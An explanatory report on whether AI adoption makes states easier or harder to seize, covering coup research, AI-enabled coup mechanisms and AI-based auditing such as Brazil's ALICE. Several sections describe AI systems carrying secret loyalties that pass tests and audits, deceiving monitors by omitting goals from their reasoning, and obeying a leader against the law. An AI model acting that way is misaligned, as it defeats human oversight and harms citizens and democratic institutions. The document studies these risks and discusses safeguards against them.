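# Whether AI adoption makes a state easier or harder to seize

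## What it means for a state to be vulnerable to seizure

Seizing power means taking or keeping control of a state by illegal or unconstitutional means. A seizure can start outside the leadership, as when army officers arrest a president, or inside it, as when a president closes parliament and rules alone. Governments, armies, police forces, auditors and citizens are adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers disagree about whether this makes a state easier or harder to seize. Nobody has yet used advanced AI to seize a state, so the evidence consists of arguments, findings about older technologies and a few early observations of AI.

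The same AI tool can help prevent one kind of seizure and enable another. Suppose a government installs a system that reads all its officials' messages and flags any that look disloyal. If some colonels are recruiting colleagues to overthrow an elected president, the system may catch them early. That would usually end the plot. According to Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey*, the government will probably learn of a plot before it begins if too many people know about it. But suppose the president has lost an election and orders officials to hide the result. Some stall, some leak the order and some refuse. The system finds them as readily as it found the colonels, and the president can dismiss them before they organise. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that such officials have long protected democracy, and that autocrats with AI surveillance will remove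 them unless the law prevents it. The system's effect depends on who reads the flags, and on whether "disloyal" means disloyal to the constitution or to the person in charge.

Something close to this tool may already exist. Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) cites two anonymous sources who said Trump administration officials had told some government employees that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to search at least one agency's communications for hostility to the president. Reuters could not confirm this. In the version of the story that Allwork.Space carried as *Musk's DOGE Uses AI to Spy on Federal Workers* (2025), the Environmental Protection Agency said it was looking at AI for administrative efficiency but did not directly address surveillance. Walker (2026), in *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications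 of Democratic Caucus Members*, reports that an aide to the Democratic leader in the US House built a program to monitor caucus members' communications. The leader's office denies that he knew about it. Neither story is about a seizure of power.

### Coups and incumbent takeovers

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares 14 earlier studies and defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt "by the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the sitting executive. Under this widely used definition, police who revolt over bad rations are mutineers, because they don't try to remove the head of government. The overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 was not a coup, because the main actors were foreigners from Tanzania's army. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 was a coup, because Iranians carried it out, though with CIA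 help. A general who bluntly advises a prime minister to resign is not attempting a coup, because giving that advice is legal. A coup attempt doesn't have to involve any deaths. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne call somewhat arbitrary.

Using this definition, Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. They still update the list and have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

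The definition leaves out rulers who seize power while already in office. Powell and Thyne dropped 52 such events from their list of candidates. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, found 495 cases in democracies and autocracies, carried out by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. These leaders may close parliaments or get round term limits, and Baturo and Tolstrup give Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Xi Jinping's China as recent examples. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, uses the term more narrowly, calling a fast and illegal grab a "self-coup" and only the slow, quasi-legal kind an incumbent takeover. The wider sense is more useful for judging a country's exposure, because the same ruler can move at either speed. Here, an incumbent takeover means a seizure in which those already in office remove the limits on their own power, whether suddenly or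 gradually.

A slow takeover by an incumbent is hard to date. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, discussed the example of Venezuela with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and an authoritarian country by 2020, but observers can't say exactly when democracy ended. Individual steps may even be lawful. This makes incumbent takeovers harder to count than coups, and any measure that relies on coup data alone will miss them.

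### Why expectations decide a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. He built a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, interviewed officers in Ghana, and compared three competing models of a coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes all three models in full.

Most of the officers Singh interviewed said they looked for the side more likely to win a coup, partly to protect their own soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. This counts against treating a coup as an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh also objects to treating a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins through weapons, speed and surprise. Singh argues that both sides want to rule the country without wrecking it,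 so they hold back force and tend to give up once they start losing.

The remaining picture, his own, is the coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so must guess what they will do. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. One officer among thousands, whose own choice barely affects the outcome, values life under the present government at 3 and life under the plotters at 1. Anyone on the losing side gets neither and also suffers a penalty. If the penalty is zero, the officer should join the plotters only if their chance of winning is above 75 per cent. If it is 10, the threshold falls to about 54 per cent. If *a* is the value of life under the plotters, *b* its value under the government and *c* the penalty, the officer joins when the plotters' chance of winning exceeds (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). As the penalty grows, this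 threshold approaches one half, whatever the officer's politics.

Plotters therefore try to convince other officers that they have already won. "You don't say 'We can win if only we have your support'", Singh told The New York Times in remarks that the Kellogg Institute reproduces. A broadcast helps because every officer hears it at once and knows that the others have heard it too. Singh used this point to explain why Juan Guaidó's call for an uprising in Venezuela failed in 2019. Guaidó announced it on Twitter at dawn, and Singh observed in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) that a commander who saw the message could not tell how many other officers had seen it. A minority can win in the same way. Davidson gave Filan the example of a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the main buildings, silences the senior commanders and claims general support on the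 radio. The rest of the army may all prefer the old government, but they won't act if none of them knows that the others prefer it too.

Critics accept much of this but doubt that beliefs are so easy to manufacture. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took over a television station and announced victory, as Singh would have advised, but still lost. The president reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach adds that ideology mattered in the plot of July 1944, because officers on both sides assumed that German soldiers would not desert Hitler while he lived. These cases seem to bear more on where expectations come from than on whether they matter, since the German officers' assumption was itself a belief about what other soldiers would do. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz raises a harder case for Singh, the Ghanaian attempt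 of 1967, in which the plotters had some control of the message but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana.

Even with that qualification, the theory is a reason to look at the soldiers, officials and others whose obedience a seizure needs and who can refuse it. AI might change how many of these people a plotter needs and what they know about one another. Officials who believe that software reads their messages will stop telling colleagues what they think, so each has to guess whether anyone else would refuse an unlawful order. This last point extends Singh's argument from soldiers in a coup to officials in an incumbent takeover, and it has less evidence behind it. Singh did include one self-coup, in Ghana in 1975, which Rabinowitz thought was an odd choice.

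### Exposure, attempts and success

Vulnerability here means how far a state's institutions, forces and technical systems leave it open to anyone who might try to seize it. This differs from the probability that somebody tries in a given year, which also depends on grievances, ambition and opportunity. A highly vulnerable state may go decades without an attempt because nobody with the means wants to make one. Vulnerability also differs from the chance that a particular attempt succeeds once begun, which depends partly on the plotters' skill and luck.

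Coup attempts became rarer after their peak in the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 that Powell and Thyne counted from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, compared with roughly half over the whole period they studied. This does not necessarily mean that states had become easier to seize. Plotters choose when to act, so the success rate also rises if those who doubt their chances don't try.

Coup datasets also differ on whether to count plots that were never carried out. The Cline Center's dataset includes conspiracies as a category, alongside realized and unrealized coups. Powell and Thyne exclude mere plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments invent or inflate plots to justify repression. If an AI monitoring system stops a real conspiracy before anyone acts, a count of overt attempts will omit it. If a ruler announces that the system has uncovered a conspiracy,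 outsiders have little way to check.

### Scores, signs and interactions

A vulnerability index scores how exposed each country is to seizure by combining several indicators, such as its history of coups or the independence of its courts, and ranks countries by the result. Researchers already publish coup forecasts and rankings of fragile states on similar lines. Whoever builds an index has to decide whether each indicator raises or lowers the score, which is called the indicator's sign. AI adoption has a positive sign if more of it raises the score, meaning the state is more vulnerable, and a negative sign if more of it lowers the score.

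It can be surprisingly hard to guess whether a factor makes coups more or less likely, and tanks are a good example. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) studied how the number of armoured vehicles per hundred ground soldiers affects the risk of a coup attempt. On the battle view of coups, armour should raise the risk because it helps plotters take the capital. On the election view, it should lower the risk because well-equipped officers have less to complain about. On the coordination view, it could do either. Tanks outside the palace make victory look settled, but they also make a split in the army far bloodier, which should deter officers from starting a coup. Choulis and colleagues expected the deterrent effect to be stronger. Their data cover 6,153 country-years (one country in one year) from 1979 to 2019, of which 155 contained an attempt. After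 controlling for military spending, wealth and type of regime, moving from no mechanization to a fairly high level was associated with a fall in the yearly probability of an attempt from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent.

A technology that makes armies stronger was therefore associated with fewer coup attempts. But the study is observational, and it uses Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, which excludes takeovers by rulers already in power. Tanks might well make coups less likely but incumbent takeovers more likely.

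The same indicator can raise one country's score and lower another's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automated police records add four points to the score of a country whose courts obey the president and subtract two from the score of a country whose courts punish misuse. This is an interaction, because the effect of AI adoption depends on institutional strength, meaning how far laws and overseers constrain those who hold power in practice. An index that averaged the two effects would add one point to each country's score, which is wrong for both.

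### Who adopts the AI

"AI adoption" is too coarse an indicator, because different groups adopt AI for different purposes. The executive's civil service uses it to process claims, draft documents and manage staff, and may eventually use it for decisions that an official could once have refused to carry out. The military can use it to plan operations and to run weapons with fewer soldiers. Police and surveillance bodies use it to search data. *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on its use at the US National Security Agency, whose cybersecurity chief said the tools can speed up work that takes days or weeks. Faster searching helps an agency look for the president's critics as much as for conspirators.

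Overseers are the legislatures, courts, auditors, press and civic groups that check the executive. With AI they could read far more contracts, budgets and orders than their staff can manage now. An overseer's involvement does not guarantee how a tool will work in practice. For example, the program that Walker describes came from inside a legislature and monitored the legislators. The last group, the public, can use AI to follow what the government does and to organise against it, but can also be deceived by propaganda that others make with AI.

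Some systems belong to more than one group. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) describes a chatbot for questions about public data on the US federal workforce. The agency that manages US civil servants runs it, but a reporter could use it to investigate a sudden run of departures from one office. For an index, it therefore matters who can use a system and for what, as well as who bought it.

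### Four positions on the direction of the effect

One view is that AI adoption makes a state easier to seize, because AI concentrates control in a few places and lets a would-be ruler manage with fewer people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) states that today even dictators rely on others. The opposite view is that adoption makes a state harder to seize, because AI allows closer monitoring of officials, spending and armed forces, which makes it harder to prepare a seizure in secret. Others expect AI to amplify whatever institutions a state already has, protecting countries with strong oversight and making those with weak oversight more vulnerable. A fourth view is that the effect depends on who is trying to seize power, since a system that protects a government from a military coup may also help that government escape the control of its courts.

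## The case that adoption makes seizure easier

Supporters of the first view think AI could replace many of the soldiers and officials whose obedience a seizure needs, and much of the workforce that keeps the economy going. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report Forethought published in April 2025. They use "coup" more broadly than Powell and Thyne do, to include incumbent takeovers and seizures by company executives.

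They describe three ways AI could make a state easier to seize. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only that leader. A developer could hide a loyalty in systems that the state then relies on. A few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. A system's "loyalty" here means whose instructions it follows when they conflict with the law or with someone else's instructions.

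### AI that obeys one leader

Forethought calls the first mechanism singular loyalty. It requires a state to give AI the work that soldiers, police or civil servants do now, and to build the systems to obey one person or a small group. Heads of state and senior commanders stand to gain most, since they already have the authority to ask for this. It would remove a check on seizing power, because robots programmed to obey would not refuse orders the way several South Korean commanders did during the 2024 crisis.

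A democracy might build an AI army that obeys the head of state even when an order is illegal, because the request could look proper. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces. Such an army would also continue current practice, in which military AI follows instructions and its human operators are responsible for keeping to the law. If an army removes the operators and changes nothing else, nobody is left to make sure the law is followed. The alternative is a weapon that sometimes rejects an order that a general insists is legal, and officers may not trust software with that judgement. In a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law requires, it isn't even clear what the weapon should do.

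Davidson is not confident that the text of the US Constitution forbids an army of robots that simply do what the president says. He told Filan's podcast AXRP that the Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control over the military, but that its drafters did not have robot soldiers in mind.

A plotter would not need to control the whole force either. Davidson suggested that a tenth might be enough if the other nine-tenths default to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. In his example of a coup without AI, a plotter with a tenth of the army had to bluff everyone else into standing aside. AI systems with this default would stand aside by design, and would keep doing so even if they learned how few the plotters were. Even a rule that keeps military AI out of politics could therefore help a plotter who controls the exceptions.

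Singular loyalty can also help a leader seize power without weapons. A head of state who replaces officials with obedient systems no longer has to worry that officials will stall, leak or refuse, and Forethought considers this most dangerous in bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it has never had the staff to use fully. It could, for instance, enforce minor rules strictly against its opponents and ignore everyone else's violations.

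The same systems would help a ruler stay in power. Strikes lose much of their force if AI can do the strikers' work. An automated police force and army would also free a dictator from depending on human supporters, who might switch sides, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They add that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters than from human ones.

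### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but covertly advances someone else's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, calls this person or group the principal. Such systems could enable a seizure only if the state deployed them widely in its government or armed forces without being able to check them fully. Forethought thinks the principal would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign government. In this scenario, testing before purchase misses the loyalty, and the developer's staff, who might have noticed it, no longer do the work.

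A chief executive who wanted to build a hidden loyalty into an AI model with today's workforce would need help from many engineers, any of whom might reveal the plan. But suppose AI systems do most of the company's research and follow the chief executive's orders. The chief executive could tell them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would help to build the generation after it and pass the loyalty on. Some years later, the army might buy systems descended from these models. It might test them thoroughly, but by then the company's AI would have had a long time to prepare them to pass the tests.

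Companies have already automated much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. The share of research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Senior staff still decide whether to release a model. The paper's concern is AI that pursues its own goals, not a scheming executive, but automation leaves fewer people in a position to notice tampering by either.

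In 2025 Forethought described deception by AI as basic and easy to discover, but that reassurance has since weakened. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small models to favour one politician under narrow conditions, and found that tests from outside mostly missed the loyalty while checks of the training data caught it. The position paper also mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both examples fall far short of a system that could hide a plan to seize a state and pass it on to its successors, but they show that developers can already build the simplest version of one.

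### Exclusive access

The third mechanism requires the least adoption by the state, which may not have to install anything in its ministries or barracks. It requires only that a few people control AI far more capable than anyone else's. They would most likely be executives of an AI company or officials in charge of a national AI project. Their advantage would keep rivals from checking their power. If everybody had AI that was superb at strategy and hacking, opposition parties, courts and other companies could use it to defend themselves.

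Forethought's rough calculation starts from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI came to use computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run the equivalent of 1 million to 10 billion workers of human ability, who would never sleep. That assumption about efficiency may be wrong, but even a million such workers would far outnumber any opposition party's staff.

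Forethought expects access to advanced AI to narrow as rising training costs reduce the number of organisations that can compete. The leading project may pull further ahead once AI speeds up AI research, and governments may merge projects for security. Access could also narrow within a project. A company might keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public and most employees, while its chief executive insists on using them without monitoring. When AI can do the research, the company no longer needs to give human researchers access.

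A small group with advanced AI might use it to hack an automated army. If one AI project has designed most of the army's systems, many may share the same flaws, so an attacker could disable some and take over others at once. Forethought also imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the military consults, to tell everyone at the same moment that a coup already has broad support. This would work much like the captured radio station in Singh's account, provided the officers who receive the message know that their colleagues use the same adviser. A president might move more slowly, using the AI to win elections, find loopholes and weaken each check on presidential power in turn, while denying any intention of doing so.

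The most extreme possibility is a secret private army. Building one normally takes years and thousands of people, and someone would report it. Forethought argues that automated laboratories and factories could do it quickly, without any workers to blow the whistle. This depends on AI far beyond anything that exists, and Davidson conceded to AXRP that it relies on the "more sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligence. A private army is also the only route to a military seizure that doesn't require the state's own forces to adopt military AI.

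### How the mechanisms combine

Forethought illustrates the combination with an invented official, Nathan Reeves, who runs a centralised American AI project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces the project's researchers with AI that obeys only him. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and the AI workforce does so. The military then deploys drones and tanks built on those systems. When the president moves to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

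Openly obedient AI inside a company makes it easy to create secretly loyal AI elsewhere, because no human has to take part. Exclusive access to the best AI helps a leader with both, since that AI can advise on how to get loyal systems into the army and check whether they are loyal enough to support a coup. Secret loyalty can also produce exclusive access, because a system might help its principal fully while performing worse for everyone else, or give the principal's opponents bad advice.

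The three are not equally dangerous on their own. Davidson told AXRP that singular loyalty could be enough, because a president with an obedient robot army doesn't need a brilliant strategy. He was much less sure about exclusive access, and thought its most obvious use would be to get loyal systems deployed. If he is right, it matters a great deal who can give orders to the armed forces' AI, even in a country where one company is far ahead.

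### An executive branch without friction

Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion from a less futuristic starting point. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, argues that the real limits on an American president are practical. The executive branch has nearly 3 million employees, and no president can know what they are all doing. Officials can delay an instruction, interpret it narrowly or simply not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein thinks AI could make this workforce governable for the first time.

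In his scenario, officials train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts to predict what the president would want. Every memo and recommendation then passes through the model. Presidents have traditionally had time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues and delegated the rest, but this "cognitive proxy" would supply a presidential opinion even on matters such as wetlands permits and organic food labelling. Staff occasionally check a few of its decisions with the president and correct the model.

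Rozenshtein also describes four ways in which AI could widen a president's powers: more frequent emergencies, propaganda on a vast scale, secret military systems that act too fast for anyone to review, and near-perfect enforcement of the law. Legislators often set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to overlook minor violations. If software detects every violation, the law becomes much harsher than its drafters intended, and prosecutors lose a practical reason for leniency.

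*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that the independence of officials also matters because they have incentives that software lacks to refuse illegal orders. A civil servant who refuses to break the law has legal protection, and one who obeys an illegal order may face prosecution under the next president. Human employees also talk to the press, which is how the public learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Government AI will have to be designed to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial actions.

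Bureaucratic friction also frustrates presidents who are acting lawfully, and O'Keefe and colleagues see benefits in a government that carries out its elected leader's policies. Better control is not itself a seizure of power, since a president whose memos all match the president's views has broken no law. The danger comes if that president later gives an unlawful order, because the official who might have refused no longer handles it. The argument also draws heavily on American constitutional law, so it may apply less well to countries where civil servants never had much independence.

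### Overseers who adopt later

O'Keefe and colleagues hypothesize that, without deliberate countermeasures, legislatures and courts won't keep up with the executive, though in principle they could use AI to do so. The executive can act as one body, while Congress needs agreement among hundreds of members who are usually more loyal to their parties than to Congress. The executive also has more work to automate. Data centres and models are easier to gain control of than the skills of millions of workers, which favours whichever institution can act decisively. AI might also complete an unlawful action before a judge can order a halt.

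Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy makes a broader version of the argument in the University of Birmingham's *Parliaments must modernise to avoid AI-induced executive dominance*. He expects parliaments in developing countries to fall furthest behind, because they may lack the money, expertise and infrastructure to examine the AI systems the executive has installed. When he wrote, the few parliaments that had begun to use AI mostly used it to transcribe debates, draft amendments and sort public submissions, which are useful tasks but don't help much with finding out who controls a police system.

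Secrecy makes the gap harder to close. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for national security AI. Even the designers of such a system can't fully explain how it reaches a decision, and classification hides the decision from most people who might question it. A legislature with excellent AI would still need the executive's permission to see the records. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument about legislatures, because better tools would not solve the problem of access. The rest is a forecast about how quickly institutions will adopt AI, which a legislature with enough money and determination could prove wrong.

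### What the argument assumes

The most dramatic scenarios require AI that can replace the people whose refusal could stop a seizure. Forethought describes systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It said in 2025 that all three mechanisms depend on AI "much more advanced" than existed then. These abilities may arrive at different times. Davidson told AXRP that strategic planning would probably come later than coding or mathematics, because it is much harder to give a model quick and reliable feedback on a political plan.

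The AI must also do what the plotter wants, or at least appear to. A president who knew that the robots had goals of their own would be foolish to give them control of the army. But Davidson's worry applies even if developers haven't worked out how to make AI obedient, because a president who wrongly believes the robots are obedient could still go ahead with the coup. The robots might later remove the president.

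The case also assumes that states will deploy these systems before they have effective safeguards. Armies are usually cautious about giving up control, so supporters of this view point to competition to explain the hurry. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders in an arms race will inevitably conclude that faster and perhaps cheaper AI should replace human operators. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since a commander may also fear that an enemy will hack the robots. Forethought, more carefully, expects rapid advances in military technology to create intense pressure and warns that officials may dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative.

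In Davidson's scenario, people object that the president could use a robot army to stage a coup, but the president pushes the programme through with the help of supporters and a record of punishing critics. That president is already very powerful, so the scenario is less convincing for a country where the legislature can withhold the money or a court can stop the programme.

### What current systems can already do

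The arguments about friction need the least new technology. Rozenshtein says that today's tools could do everything he describes, or will within a few years, and he told Executive Functions that his claim is about the next three to five years of AI, not artificial general intelligence. Systems in late 2026 could easily check memos against a president's stated views. He also gives the example of Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for analysing video, in which 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000. A plotter who needed that work would have far fewer people to win over, although it's unclear how many of the original 2,000 would have refused an unlawful order.

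American officials already use AI widely. Over 60 per cent of federal employees use it daily, according to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) cites a government inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses. Yet O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not fundamentally transformed how the executive branch works. Both can be true, because an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still refuse to send them.

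Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that Claude reportedly played a part in the American raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting against Iran. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could withdraw it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. The same paper describes an executive order that gives parts of the government access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, a mild form of exclusive access. A month's lead matters little while models improve gradually, but it could matter a great deal if AI research sped up as much as Forethought expects.

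The rest of the case depends on stronger AI systems than exist today. No army can yet replace its infantry with robots, and nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty can persist through several generations of frontier models and then lead a model to direct a coup. Evidence about today's AI supports the claim that officials are becoming easier to monitor and, for some tasks, to replace, but only argument supports the claim that one person could seize a country with no human help.

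### Adoption with safeguards

Forethought argues that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early, and it does not conclude that states should avoid AI. It recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that developers share strategic AI widely so that no small group has sole access to it.

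Forethought suggests two ways to divide control of autonomous weapons in the armed forces. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general still has to go through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require approval from several people before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The state should also buy from several suppliers, but that will not be enough if they all use the same company's AI to design their weapons, because a hidden loyalty in that AI could end up in every supplier's weapons.

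Forethought admits that a leader bent on seizing power might remove these safeguards first. It replies that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that many would-be plotters will act only if they happen to find an opening. The first reply is less persuasive than the second. In a later policy paper, Forethought observes that government contracts often bar AI companies from keeping any data on how officials use their systems, so a company may never learn that someone has broken its terms.

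Laws have weaknesses too. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring Congress to approve advanced AI before the executive uses it for the functions most open to abuse. But Rozenshtein points out that a president can veto limits on presidential power or interpret them narrowly, and that a human who must approve each decision may end up approving everything. He says he is more confident in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

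These doubts concern how long safeguards would last under a determined leader. They don't change the main qualification, which is that the claim is about adoption without safeguards. Two countries with the same number of military robots could differ greatly in how easy they are to seize if one requires several independent officers to approve an order and the other requires only the president's approval.

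## The case that adoption makes seizure harder

Anyone preparing to seize a state has to move money, reassign troops, draft orders and sound out colleagues, usually while hiding the purpose. Forethought argues in its 2026 policy paper that takeovers typically need secrecy, because too many people would resist them if they knew. Those who think AI adoption makes a state harder to seize expect adoption to remove much of this secrecy. They also hope that AI systems will refuse unlawful orders, as some officials do now.

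### Records that other systems can check

A president who wants an official to suppress an election result can ask in person, without leaving a written record. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, gets its instructions as text. The agency running it can store those instructions, along with every file the agent opened and every message it sent. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. Forethought therefore considers AI systems "in principle much more auditable than humans", and suggests that other AI systems could read the records and flag suspicious behaviour. Human inspectors would struggle to keep up alone because the agents work so fast.

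Schneier and Sanders, in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, point out that an executive can easily change the instructions of a model that automates government work, but would find it hard to steer a large civil service. They present this as a danger, but changing the instructions also leaves evidence. Any auditor who can open the file will see a line telling the model to reject grant applications from opposition towns, whereas it is hard to prove that a president has pressured a thousand officials through hints and promotions.

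However, auditors may not be able to see records of how the government uses AI. An agency can keep no records, delete them, or show them only to the president's staff. Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logging of the government's AI use and to treat the logs as federal records. It also wants automated warnings sent to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign-intelligence surveillance. Forethought would give the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and let whistleblowers in that field talk to Congress. It says that democratic oversight of AI in surveillance and the use of force does not exist yet and is not on track to. Even complete logs might not reveal a system's hidden loyalty, since the system could leave it out of its written reasoning.

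### Checking every purchase

Auditors have never had enough staff to read everything, so they take samples. Suppose a minister hides ten payments to a private militia among thousands of ordinary ones. Auditors who check a random share *f* of all payments will miss all *k* hidden ones with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, which is about 60 per cent for a 5 per cent sample and ten hidden payments. Software that reads every payment and flags a suspicious one half the time would miss all ten about once in a thousand times if its errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a minister who learned how to disguise one payment could disguise the other nine the same way.

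Brazil has some of the best-documented tools of this kind. Two bodies there use software called ALICE to check public purchasing. The Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) audits the federal executive from inside, and the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) audits it from outside.

In *ALICE*, Borges, Belga and colleagues describe the CGU's version, which they helped to build. The CGU has about 1,157 people working on audits and faces some 13,000 purchasing processes a month. ALICE analyses about 500 a day and runs more than 40 tests on each. Some tests search the documents for conditions that would shut out competitors. Others look up the bidders in government databases, including lists of banned companies, or compare prices with past purchases. A critical alert automatically creates a task for an auditor, who decides whether anything is wrong. An audit that starts this way can take as little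 as 8 days, against an average of 400 for a conventional one. The 8 days is a best case, so the typical gain is probably smaller, but even a much smaller one would let auditors step in before the government awards a contract. According to the CGU's *Relatório de Gestão* (2026), ALICE contributed to 70 financial benefits in 2025, worth R$2.98 billion, or roughly half a billion US dollars.

The Court of Accounts has been testing a newer version that uses language models. One agent sorts purchases into categories, another compares the prices of similar items, and a third reviews the categories weekly, though a person must approve any changes. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation on a pilot with eight organisations, reports that one audit team completed four investigations in the three hours it used to spend on one. Auditors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul used the tool to identify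 overpricing, which they confirmed through on-site inspections. TCU gives a success rate of 70 to 75 per cent and argues that pursuing near-perfect results would cost far more than it was worth. It cites 1.5 million items a month as both the tool's present scale and a goal for expansion, so the current coverage is unclear.

Checking everything still costs money. Each organisation in the pilot chooses how large a purchase must be before the software analyses it fully. A threshold of about $2,000 catches more irregularities than one of $190,000, but it also raises computing bills and gives staff more alerts to investigate. A plotter who knew the threshold could avoid full analysis by keeping each purchase below it.

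Some alerts are also wrong. The *Matriz de Evidências*, from a Brazilian defence ministry review of ALICE's alerts, includes an alert about a tender that required a professional registration. The reviewers found that bidders had to show the registration only after winning the contract, and that nobody had lost the tender because of it. A few such alerts do little harm, but thousands could cause reviewers to miss an important one.

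### Catching fraud is not catching a seizure

The Brazilian figures show that software can help auditors find irregular purchases, but not that it can help anyone find a plot against the state. Menezes (2022) studied the Court of Accounts' version of ALICE from 2017 to 2020 and found that it had protected R$291.4 million from improper spending, but that officials were seldom held responsible for fraud or corruption as a result of its findings. Such a tool is unlikely to lead often to conspirators, who have more reason to hide than corrupt officials do.

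Many seizures would also leave nothing for a purchasing audit to find because they require no purchases, as when colonels use tanks they already command or a president ignores a court ruling. Spending records would matter more for a slower or more elaborate plan, such as equipping a private force or paying officers for their support. For now, there is evidence only for the first step of the argument that better audits would expose these plans.

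Purchases of AI itself may be the most useful ones to watch. Between April 2022 and February 2023, the Court of Accounts used ALICE to help monitor the federal government's technology purchases. TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação* reports that it analysed 95 tenders worth more than R$6 billion, of which 29 were for software. Unless a ministry bought a surveillance system in secret, an overseer that did this routinely could learn of the purchase and ask who would control the system before it arrived.

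### Capacity that overseers could not afford

A legislature may have the right to question the executive but lack the staff to do it well. Schneier and Sanders observe that legislators, especially in states and towns, have long turned to lobbyists for help drafting bills, and that an AI tool is now often just as easy to use. In 2023 a Brazilian city councillor passed what they describe as the first enacted law written by AI. The same tools could help a small office read a 900-page emergency bill overnight and find any clause that would let the president postpone an election.

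Auditors already use AI for more than purchasing. *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Netherlands Court of Audit relied heavily on AI to find where the state was paying for energy-saving measures that were already compulsory. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that a US inspector general uses a chatbot to review interview transcripts, documents and other inspection data from veterans' healthcare facilities. Both projects involve the slow reading that limits what an overseer can check, though neither concerns a seizure.

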